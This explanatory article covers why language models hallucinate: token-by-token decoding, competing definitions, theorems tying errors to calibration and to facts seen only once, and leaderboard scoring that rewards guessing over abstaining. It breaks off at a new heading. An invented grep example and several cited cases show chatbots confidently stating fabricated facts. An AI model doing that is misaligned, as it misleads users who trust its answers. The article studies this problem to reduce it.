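# Hallucination in language models and how word-by-word generation sustains fabricated answers

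## How a chatbot writes an answer and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. When a chatbot states something false in fluent, confident prose, people usually call it a hallucination. The best-documented cases come from the courts. Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions confirming that someone submitted AI-hallucinated material. It contained 116 cases on 25 May 2025 and 168 by 3 July, according to posts tagged “hallucinations” on software developer Simon Willison's weblog.

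In a smaller, invented example, a user is searching a folder of log files with grep, a Unix program that prints every line matching a pattern, and asks a chatbot how to sort the results by date. The chatbot replies "Use grep --sort=date" and explains that the option puts matches from the newest files first. The user tries it, gets an error message and complains. The chatbot apologises for the confusion and suggests "grep --order-by=mtime" instead, with an equally fluent explanation. Neither option exists. The manual page *grep(1)* lists the options of GNU grep, the version on most Linux systems, and none of them sorts anything. The longer manual, GNU's *grep* (2023), describes no sorting either. The chatbot could have correctly answered that grep cannot sort by date, but that the user can pass the names of the matching files to the program ls, which can list them by time ("grep -lZ PATTERN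 * | xargs -0 ls -t").

### One token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. At each step, the model processes its context, which consists of the operator's instructions, the conversation, and its own answer so far. It computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks one token, appends it to the context, and runs the model again. This process, called autoregressive generation, repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

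The step-by-step probabilities fix the probability of the whole answer. Write $x$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer $y$. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This is the chain rule of probability. Each factor is the chance of one token given the question and all the answer's earlier tokens.

The grep question illustrates the rule, with made-up probabilities and short phrases standing in for single tokens. Suppose the answer opens with "Use" at 0.6, "There is no" at 0.3, and anything else at 0.1. After "Use", the continuation "grep --" has probability 0.9, and after that "sort=date" has 0.5, with most of the rest spread over other option names. The false command then has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27. After "There is no", the words "such option" have probability 0.95, so the correct answer has probability 0.3 ×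 0.95 = 0.285. Before the first word, the chance that the answer will state that no such option exists is about 0.3. Once the answer reads "Use grep --", that chance is 0.01, because the context has changed while the model and the facts about grep have stayed the same.

The software picks a token from the probabilities in a separate step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. On the grep question, it always starts with "Use" and goes on to the false command, even though the honest sentence as a whole is slightly more probable (0.285 against 0.27). The mathematician Adnan Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, calls greedy decoding myopic because choosing the most probable token at each step does not always give the most probable sentence.

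Most chatbots sample the next token instead. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart blindly at a line of length one, divided into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. The piece the dart hits is the next token. "Use" gets hit in 60% of throws and "There is no" in 30%, so two users with the same question can get opposite answers. A setting called temperature resizes the pieces before the throw by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to one. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. At $T = 0.5$ the probabilities of the three openings go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 (counting "anything else" as one opening). At $T = 2$ they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. People often recommend lowering the temperature to reduce hallucination, but here it makes the false start, "Use", more frequent. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing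 and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that temperature changes how the software draws on the model's probabilities but not what the model has learned.

Sampling itself causes some errors. Every token in the vocabulary has some probability of being drawn, and Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible ones together have a 3% chance at each step. Over 500 tokens, drawing at least one of them is then almost certain. Chat products therefore usually exclude the least likely tokens before the draw, for instance by keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90 or 95%. This helps prevent stray nonsense words, but not "Use grep --sort=date", where the most likely token was chosen at every step.

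Cautious decoding, which favours the most probable tokens, does not necessarily make answers truer, because typical text can be false. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, argue that it does help, since the top token is the least likely to be an error if the model's probabilities are good estimates. But error here means a mismatch with the text that would typically come next. They tested a small Llama 3 model by asking which river flows through Braunschweig (it is the Oker) and raising, in steps, the minimum probability a token needed to be eligible for sampling. With no minimum, the model produced "Ocker", which is not a river. At 6% it gave the Oste, a real river in the wrong place. At 15% it gave the Oder and then, in the same sentence, produced the statement that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. Fingscheidt and colleagues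 see a trend towards truthfulness in these answers, but they put only one question to one small model, and the correct river never appeared.

Nothing in the basic loop deletes a token. When "Oder" was generated, the software added it to the context, and every later step processed it along with the question. The model could still contradict the word, and did, but it could not remove it. Fingscheidt and colleagues compare this to dictating a letter to a scribe who never crosses anything out. Similarly, in the grep answer, the model could still generate a "however" after "--sort", but the option stays in the context and affects each word of the explanation that follows. An early error can therefore lead to further errors, which researchers call snowballing. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer use the same loop, so a bad early guess in the reasoning also stays in the context.

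The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and the result is a base model. If you ask a base model about sorting grep's results, it may continue with a forum reply or with three more questions of the same sort, since either is likely to follow such a question. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes the second stage, in which developers train the model further to follow users' instructions. The result is a chat model, which generates text in the same way but with different probabilities. Developers could in principle use this stage to raise the probability of "There is no" from 0.3 to 0.9, and much of the argument about hallucination concerns why training so often rewards a guess instead. Aboulalaâ observes that no term in the first stage's training objective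 refers to the world. A high probability indicates that a sentence is typical, and chatbots are useful because typical sentences are often true.

### False to the world, or false to a text

A hallucination, in the sense that fits the grep case, is a plausible statement that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported. A hallucination that invents something specific, such as a command option, a reference or a date, is a fabrication. A model that lacks the answer can instead abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying "I don't know."

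That definition does not specify what the statement should be checked against, and researchers have answered this differently over time. According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, the word was first used in machine translation for output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to mean fluent falsehood in general. Surveys now commonly distinguish two kinds. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "factuality hallucination" for text that conflicts with the world, including fabrication, and "faithfulness hallucination" for text that conflicts with the user's material or instructions. As an example of the second kind, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025)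 describes an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying that the regulator rejected it.

An answer can be true of the world and still contradict the text the model was given. Suppose the user's company has its own modified grep with a date option, and the user pastes that version's manual into the chat. A model that answers "grep has no such option" is then right about GNU grep but contradicts the manual. Liu and colleagues give a similar example in which a model reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while someone who tests general knowledge might call it correct.

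Their solution is to make the standard explicit. Whoever judges an answer must state a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real program), what part of it the model could see, and a policy $P$ for which source wins when sources conflict. The judge then breaks the answer $y$ to the input $x$ into a set of separate claims $C(y)$ and marks each one true, false or unknown. The answer hallucinates, relative to that standard, if and only if

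$$\exists\, c \in C(y): \; T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false},$$

where $T$ is the function that does the marking. For the grep answer, $W$ is GNU grep itself, the model saw none of it, and the claim that an option "--sort" exists comes out false. One false claim is enough. A claim of unknown status does not count, and here the definition is narrower than the summarisation researchers' usage, under which lack of support was already a fault.

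Some errors are not hallucinations. A chatbot might correctly say that "ls -t" puts the newest file first, then tell the user to look for the newest file on the last line. The model has drawn a bad conclusion from a true premise without inventing anything. Liu and colleagues would keep such cases separate, distinguishing a false picture of the world from a poor plan based on a correct one. Lamba and colleagues define hallucination much more broadly and include logical contradiction. The drawback of the broader definition is that a remedy for missing facts, such as a search tool, will do little for a faulty inference, and a single error rate covering both hides the difference.

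Liu and colleagues also set aside a third class, "incentive errors", where a model may register its own uncertainty but has been trained to sound confident anyway. This seems a mistake, or at least hard to reconcile with their own formula, which depends only on the claims in the output. The claim that "grep --sort=date" works is false whatever happened inside the model. It would be odd to need experiments on whether the model had some signal that it was guessing before deciding whether to call the claim a hallucination.

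### The dispute over the word

Few people who work on the problem like the term "hallucination". *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of how published papers define it, found little agreement and listed substitutes, including "delusion" and "fact fabrication". "Confabulation" is probably the most popular. Psychiatrists use it for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) argues for the word partly because it does not imply that a model perceives anything or acts with malice. But the word is still borrowed from psychiatry, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) gives it a second technical meaning, using it only for wrong outputs that persist through every change of prompt, random seed and temperature.

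The blogger Scott Alexander prefers "guess" to "hallucination". His Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares the model to a pupil who answers every exam question because a blank scores zero. Embarrassment keeps most pupils from inventing whole essays, but a model has none. The comparison fits the arithmetic above quite well, because choosing "Use" at a probability of 0.6 is a bet. But the user never sees the 0.6 and receives the guess as a fact, which only the word "shameless" hints at.

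In 2024, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow proposed replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to its truth. They argue that ChatGPT either has no intentions, and so no intention to convey truths, or has intentions that come from a design aimed at human-like text, in which truth matters only so far as true sentences are also likely ones. The label then covers correct answers too. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had made a similar point in a passage that Willison (2023) reposted, writing that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do" and that people complain only when the result is false. Both are right that the same process produces true and false answers. But Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replies that indifference is not built in. Models can bullshit by answering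 factual questions without first assessing the content for truth, but they need not if they have suitable guardrails, and how much they bullshit will vary from one model to the next.

Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking online information, objects that the term "hallucination" "has become nearly worthless" because people now apply it to any error or imperfect summary (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Is the LLM response wrong*). It used to mean claims with no basis in any known source. Caulfield's example is a Google AI answer that wrongly described a photograph because it had accurately summarised web pages that were wrong. Willison had met the same objection in December 2024, after using the word for a Google overview that announced a sequel to the film *Encanto*. The overview's source was a wiki of fan-made ideas. Willison conceded that the model had handled the text it received correctly,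 but maintained that the system as a whole had given users false information. Under the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the two sides are using different reference worlds, the retrieved pages for the objectors and the film business for Willison.

The grep answer meets Caulfield's stricter test better than either of these, since no source misled the model. Even so, "from nothing" is a little strong, because the invented option is similar to two real ones. The GNU program ls accepts "--sort=time", as the copy of its manual at manpagez shows, and ripgrep, a rival search tool, has "--sort modified", according to the guide *sorting results*.

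## Why training teaches a model to guess

In May 2025, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday, adding that it should respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, uses the exchange to introduce a two-part explanation. A base model guesses because predicting text well means spreading probability over plausible facts that the model cannot tell apart. Chat training then leaves much of the guessing in place, because the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know". In April 2026 Nature published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*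 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), with a new experiment on the second part of the explanation.

### Errors from error-free text

Some false answers repeat false training text. To exclude these, Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors and ask whether a model trained on it would still make some. A model can avoid errors entirely by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting training documents at random. But such a model would predict text poorly, and the first stage of training rewards good prediction. Kalai and colleagues therefore need to show that a model that predicts text well will make errors.

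The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of telling them from false ones. A finite set of plausible texts is divided into $V$, the valid ones, and $E$, the errors, which contain $|V|$ and $|E|$ texts. Training text follows a probability distribution $p$, which gives errors zero probability. The trained model is another distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\text{err} = \hat p(E)$, is the chance that a text sampled from it is false.

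The easier task is a sort of quiz, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. A fair coin decides where each text comes from: on heads the quizmaster draws it from $p$, and on tails picks any member of $E$ with equal chance. The player has to decide whether the text is valid. Any language model can play, by looking up the probability it gives to the text and answering "valid" if that is above $1/|E|$. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of texts it misjudges. Then, by Theorem 1 of the Nature version,

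$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The last term is $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of texts that the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$. It measures the gap between how often the model generates texts from $T$ and how often they occur in the training distribution. A small $\delta$ means the model is calibrated, at least in this weak sense.

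Suppose the texts are statements of one person's birthday that is not in the training sample, so 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, so it errs 364/365 of the time, or 0.99726. In the quiz, the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is just below that, so the model always answers "not valid". This is wrong only for the true date, which comes up half the time, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. No date is above the threshold, so $T$ is empty and $\delta = 0$. The bound is then $2 \times \tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{364} = 0.99725$, less than one part in 100,000 below the actual error rate.

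The proof of the theorem counts two kinds of mistake in the quiz. The first is a false text above the threshold. Each of these adds more than $1/|E|$ to the error rate but only $1/(2|E|)$ to the quiz mistakes, since the quizmaster picks it with that probability. This accounts for the factor of two. The second is a true text below the threshold. Suppose 30% of training text lies below it. A calibrated model must then generate texts from below the threshold within $\delta$ of 30% of the time. Nearly all of these must be false, because there are at most $|V|$ true texts below the threshold and the model gives each a probability of at most $1/|E|$.

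This step of the argument depends on calibration, and Kalai and colleagues give a short reason to expect it. The first stage of training minimises the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over training texts $x$. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every text in $T$ by some factor $s$, and rescale so that all the probabilities sum to one. The slope of the training loss at $s = 1$ is then $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, whose size is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, slightly raising or lowering $s$ would reduce the loss, so an easy improvement remains. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this. The base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and they matched less well after reinforcement learning.

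Calibration, usually a virtue, leads to fabricated answers here. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday is well calibrated if it gives each date a probability of 1/365, but the user sees only the date the model samples.

The theorem allows a model to avoid errors by always abstaining. If "I don't know" counts as a valid text and the training text always gives a date, the abstaining model never errs. But it puts all its probability on a text that the training distribution never produces, so $\delta = 1$ and the bound drops below zero. Training the model further to predict text would lower $\delta$, and the model would go back to guessing.

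The theorem concerns the probabilities of whole texts and does not refer to the order in which a model writes its words. It would hold equally for a model that produced each answer all at once.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays missing from the training text are an extreme case. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already offered a way to estimate how common such cases are. The paper starts from the difference between predicting and generating. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. But a model that writes a whole sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, on which day and why will nearly always be wrong, because possible lunches vastly outnumber real ones. Such facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule lets a model work out other lunches from the ones in its training text. By contrast, a model can in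 principle learn the rule that makes 572 smaller than 120,523, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such arithmetic wrong.

Kalai and Vempala estimate how many arbitrary facts are missing from the training text, using a method that Alan Turing devised. If a naturalist nets 1,000 butterflies and 200 of them are each the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is an estimate of the share that is missing from it. A calibrated model can only guess at the missing facts, and if false versions greatly outnumber true ones, nearly every guess is wrong.

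Their theorem had neither questions nor abstentions in it. It covered models that generate text unprompted, with at most one fact per document, and assumed that, given the training text, no unseen statement was more likely to be true than any other. The later work drops some of this. Call a question a singleton if the $N$ training examples answer it exactly once, not counting "I don't know", and let $\text{sr}$ be the number of singletons divided by $N$. Theorem 3 of the Nature version (Theorem 2 in the preprint) covers questions whose right answers are random and unrelated to one another. With probability at least 99%,

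$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta ,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The "about" matters for small collections. With a billion training examples and a calibrated model the floor is 18.9%, but with a million it is only 7.7%.

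The proof relies on the fact that a learner's output cannot depend on answers it has never seen, so we can treat those answers as if they were chosen after training. The proofs published with *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also construct a learner that comes very close to the lower bound. It memorises every answer in its training data. On an unseen question it abstains exactly as often as the training distribution does, and otherwise picks an answer at random.

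That learner also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. People who write that they don't know someone's birthday are reporting a gap in their own knowledge. A model that predicts such text well learns how often people write this about a given kind of question, which may be unrelated to what its training text contained.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using models small enough to control completely. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share went from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50%. It did not reach 100% because the models also became less calibrated, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration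 from the share of facts that appear only once.

They then made some models miscalibrated on purpose. In fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, they repeated 5% of a set of invented biographies ten times over in the final stage. With T5-Small, an older model, false statements fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. This is good evidence that calibration plays the part the theorem gives it. It is less promising as a remedy, since late repetition increased false statements in the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Early repetition helped those, but only by 8–10%. (Kalai and Vempala were the paper's reviewers, as its published version discloses.)

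The singleton result does not explain every fabrication. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, yet few books and articles should be singletons, because they are mentioned repeatedly in catalogues, CVs and footnotes. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. A poor model can produce errors even when the data are ample. Models of the 1980s and 1990s that looked only at the previous two words had no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so they were wrong at least half the time when both were equally common. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it reads the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out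 the word and counted one D.

The grep answer probably belongs with the invented references. Copies of grep's manual are all over the web, so its list of options is not a singleton. But sentences stating that grep has no option for sorting by date must be rare. A person can work that out by reading the list, but a model that predicts text has few examples of anyone saying so and a great many in which someone answers a question about a command with a command.

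### Whether every system must hallucinate

The claim that calibrated language models must hallucinate does not mean that all language models must. Kalai and Vempala warn against this misreading in their introduction, and the 2025 preprint has a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". It describes a system that would never hallucinate because it uses a database of questions and answers, plus a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to anything else. Though limited, that system is enough to refute the general claim. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that abstaining does not require a large model. A small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer would be.

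Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue for the general claim from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot do. They treat a model as a program that turns each question into an answer, and the truth as a function $f$ that gives each question its one correct answer. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with $f$ somewhere. The proof goes back to Georg Cantor's argument that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in some class, at every stage of training, as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. Then define the truth so that

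$$f(s_i) \neq h_i(s_i) \quad \text{for every } i .$$

Model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on. If $f(s_i)$ has to differ from the answers of all the models up to $h_i$, each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The mathematics is sound, but Xu and colleagues choose the truth, $f$, after looking at the models' answers, in order to contradict them. Real facts, such as which options GNU grep has, are not set that way. The theorem rules out a model that would be right whatever the truth happened to be, which is a very demanding standard. Xu and colleagues do give some more natural examples, such as listing every string of length $n$ made from two characters. The list doubles in length each time $n$ grows by one, so a model that works within a modest time limit cannot finish it for large $n$. But failing to finish a long list is a different kind of failure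 from inventing a command option.

Read literally, the paper's definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination because it is not the correct answer. In its discussion, though, the paper concedes that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. It also exempts systems that can consult a database or a search engine. The remaining claim is that a model that keeps answering questions outside its training data, with no outside help, will be wrong in some possible world. That is surely right, but it doesn't tell us how often the model will be wrong.

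*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that give probabilities instead of single answers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens it by showing that there is one truth function that every model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. As the title indicates, these errors can still be rare. Suppose users ask the first question on the list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that is right about the first twenty questions and wrong about all the others makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter one only about once in a million questions.

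So neither line of argument shows that a chatbot has to invent an option for grep. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will tend to guess, but developers then train the model further. This leaves the question of why the guessing survives that training.

### Tests that give nothing for a blank

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the user had seen the letters, though all had extensive chat training.

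The proposed explanation is that models guess for the same reason as Scott Alexander's pupil who never leaves a blank. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. Game theorists would call guessing a dominant strategy, because it never scores worse than abstaining and sometimes scores better.

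To see how widespread such grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests from four public leaderboards in mid-2025. They include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro; SWE-bench, in which models repair real software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that does not help the user is meant to get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing factual errors or hallucinations is meant to get 5 or 6. Some tests do reward abstention, and one of the four leaderboards belongs to a large collection that contains some of them, but they do not count toward the headline scores.

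The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is old: take off points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $L = t/(1-t)$. A model with probability $q$ of being right expects to score

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} ,$$

which is positive exactly when $q > t$. So the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above $t$. A threshold of 0.5 goes with a penalty of 1, 0.75 with 3, and 0.9 with 9. (The preprint gives 2 for the middle one, which is a slip.) With $t = 0$ there is no penalty, and one should always guess. What is newer is the suggestion to state the penalty in the question, as some human exams do, which they call an open rubric. They also want it added to the tests people already watch, because a separate hallucination test would carry little weight beside all the others.

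Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how current scoring rewards guessing. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and rarely declined to answer. The company's later GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave false answers more than three times as often. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction to make a best guess because only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining. It got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

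The main experiment in the Nature version, run in February 2026, tests whether a developer who cares about scores would want to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. A model answers the question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and if they don't, the model abstains. Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of the time, first with the plain SimpleQA questions (the closed rubric) and then with the scoring stated. Each cell in the table gives the result without the consistency check, then with it. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores by subtraction, so rounding may put them off by a point.

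| Model | Right, closed rubric | Wrong, closed rubric | Right, open rubric, no penalty | Score, open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

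With the closed rubric, the check removes between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removes some right ones, so every model would drop on a leaderboard that reports only accuracy. When the scoring is stated, every model does better with the check, whether or not there is a penalty.

The no-penalty result is weaker than it looks. Abstaining makes no sense when a model has been told to guess, so in that condition Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a different prompt to pick the better of the two answers. It is not very surprising that this beats a single guess. The comparison with a penalty is fairer, and there the check does help all four.

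The experiment also showed that announcing the penalty was not enough. The four models without the check abstained more often as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

It is harder to say how much of the hallucination in chatbots comes from leaderboards, because nobody in these experiments trained two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. The results directly show only that current scores would count against a particular remedy. Leaderboards influence models through developers, who consider the scores when they choose data and methods and decide which models to release. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It also released GPT-5-mini, which was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA but wrong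 far less often. This suggests that the pressure to score well is real but that developers can resist it.

Scoring during training may matter more than benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the same criticism of benchmarks to reward models, which score a chat model's answers during reinforcement learning. If a reward model scores long, confident answers higher than accurate ones, it will steer the chat model towards detailed fabrications, regardless of how leaderboards are scored. The paper also notes that language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, even when these contain errors.

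The grep question shows another gap in the exam explanation. Saying that grep has no such option is a correct answer, not an abstention. A right-or-wrong test could give it full marks, but only if the test included questions of that sort. In most exams, every question has an answer of the expected kind, so training a model to do well on them does little to teach it to say that an option a user asks for doesn't exist.

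### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Chat training may also teach guessing more directly. It usually includes fine-tuning on example questions with good answers, many of them written by people who may know things the model does not. If an example asks who founded some small company, and the base model has never come across the founder, training on the answer might teach the model that name, or it might teach the model to answer questions about founders with a name even when it doesn't know the right one.

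Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tried to separate these possibilities using Google's PaLM 2-S. To find out which facts the base model already had, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking its most probable answer and sampling sixteen others. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

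The model was slow to learn the unknown facts. After five to ten passes through the examples, when performance on held-out questions peaked, it had picked up most of the known ones and few of the unknown, and the unknown ones had done no harm. The harm came with further training. After fifty passes the model had memorised everything, and the more unknown facts there were in the set, the worse it did on the test. A simple formula fits the results well:

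$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u ,$$

where accuracy is in per cent, and $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown facts the model has learned. So each new fact costs about as much as each familiar one gains. The damage also spread to kinds of question that were not in the training set, although it was smaller there.

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on facts it did not know, then tested it on questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly. It scored 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after fifty passes through the training data. The drop seems to reflect a learned habit of answering without drawing on knowledge more than a lack of knowledge, which is also how Gekhman and colleagues interpret it. They tested only one model, on short questions, and treated any fall in accuracy as a rise in hallucination.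 They note that the developers of Llama 3 applied the finding by keeping their fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model already knew.

Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which the model already knew half the answers and replaced the unknown ones with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model trained on this set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After fifty passes through the set, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8%. A model trained on the same set with its original answers answered every test question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after fifty passes.

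But 61.8% of 58.7% is only 36%. Over all the questions, the model that had learned to abstain gave fewer right answers than the one that had not, so a leaderboard that scores answers only as right or wrong would rank it lower. The experiment was designed for another purpose, but it shows the problem Kalai and colleagues describe.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reach a more general conclusion in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. When a fine-tuned model meets a question beyond its knowledge, its answer tends to resemble the fine-tuning answers to other questions beyond its knowledge. If those answers were specific and confident, the model's answer tends to be too, and if they were "I don't know", the model tends to produce that. On this view, the form of a fabrication, such as a plausible option name in the right place, comes partly from the fine-tuning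 examples that the model could not have answered itself.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a result from the same year in which a model that had learned new facts also became more likely to produce names from those facts where they were irrelevant. This mechanism differs from a general habit of answering because it predicts which wrong answers will appear. The paper also points out that earlier studies mostly mixed several kinds of knowledge in one training set, which makes it hard to tell which kind causes the harm.

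### The objection that a model never chooses

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the incentive account by objecting to the word "guess". A pupil who guesses could have left the question blank, but the paper argues that a language model has no such option because it only ever computes the next token. On this view, incentives can change the style of what the model generates but cannot enable it to hold back, so changing how tests are scored will not remove hallucination.

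The description of the mechanism is accurate, but the conclusion does not seem to follow. "I don't know" is a string of tokens, and training can raise its probability just as it could raise that of "There is no" in the grep example. On SimpleQA, the same GPT-5-mini model declined 63.2% of the questions when asked plainly and 1.5% when told to guess. Even if this difference is only one of style, it determines whether the user gets a false answer.

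The objection is stronger against the idea that a model weighs its chances. A model can follow the rule of answering only above a confidence of $t$ only if it has some measure of confidence, and the rule helps only if that confidence tends to be higher when the model is right. Without such a measure, training could still make a model abstain more often, but on the wrong questions, much as the learner in the singleton proof does. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the model answered a little over half of the new questions and did much better on those than a model that answered everything. So something inside it must have distinguished, at least roughly, the questions it could answer from those it could not.

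## How a model signals internally whether it knows

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. If a model separates the questions it can answer from those it cannot, as the fine-tuning experiments suggest, its activations should differ between the two. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for this difference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found that the model declines to answer by default, and answers when something it recognises in the question switches that default off.

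### Declining as the default

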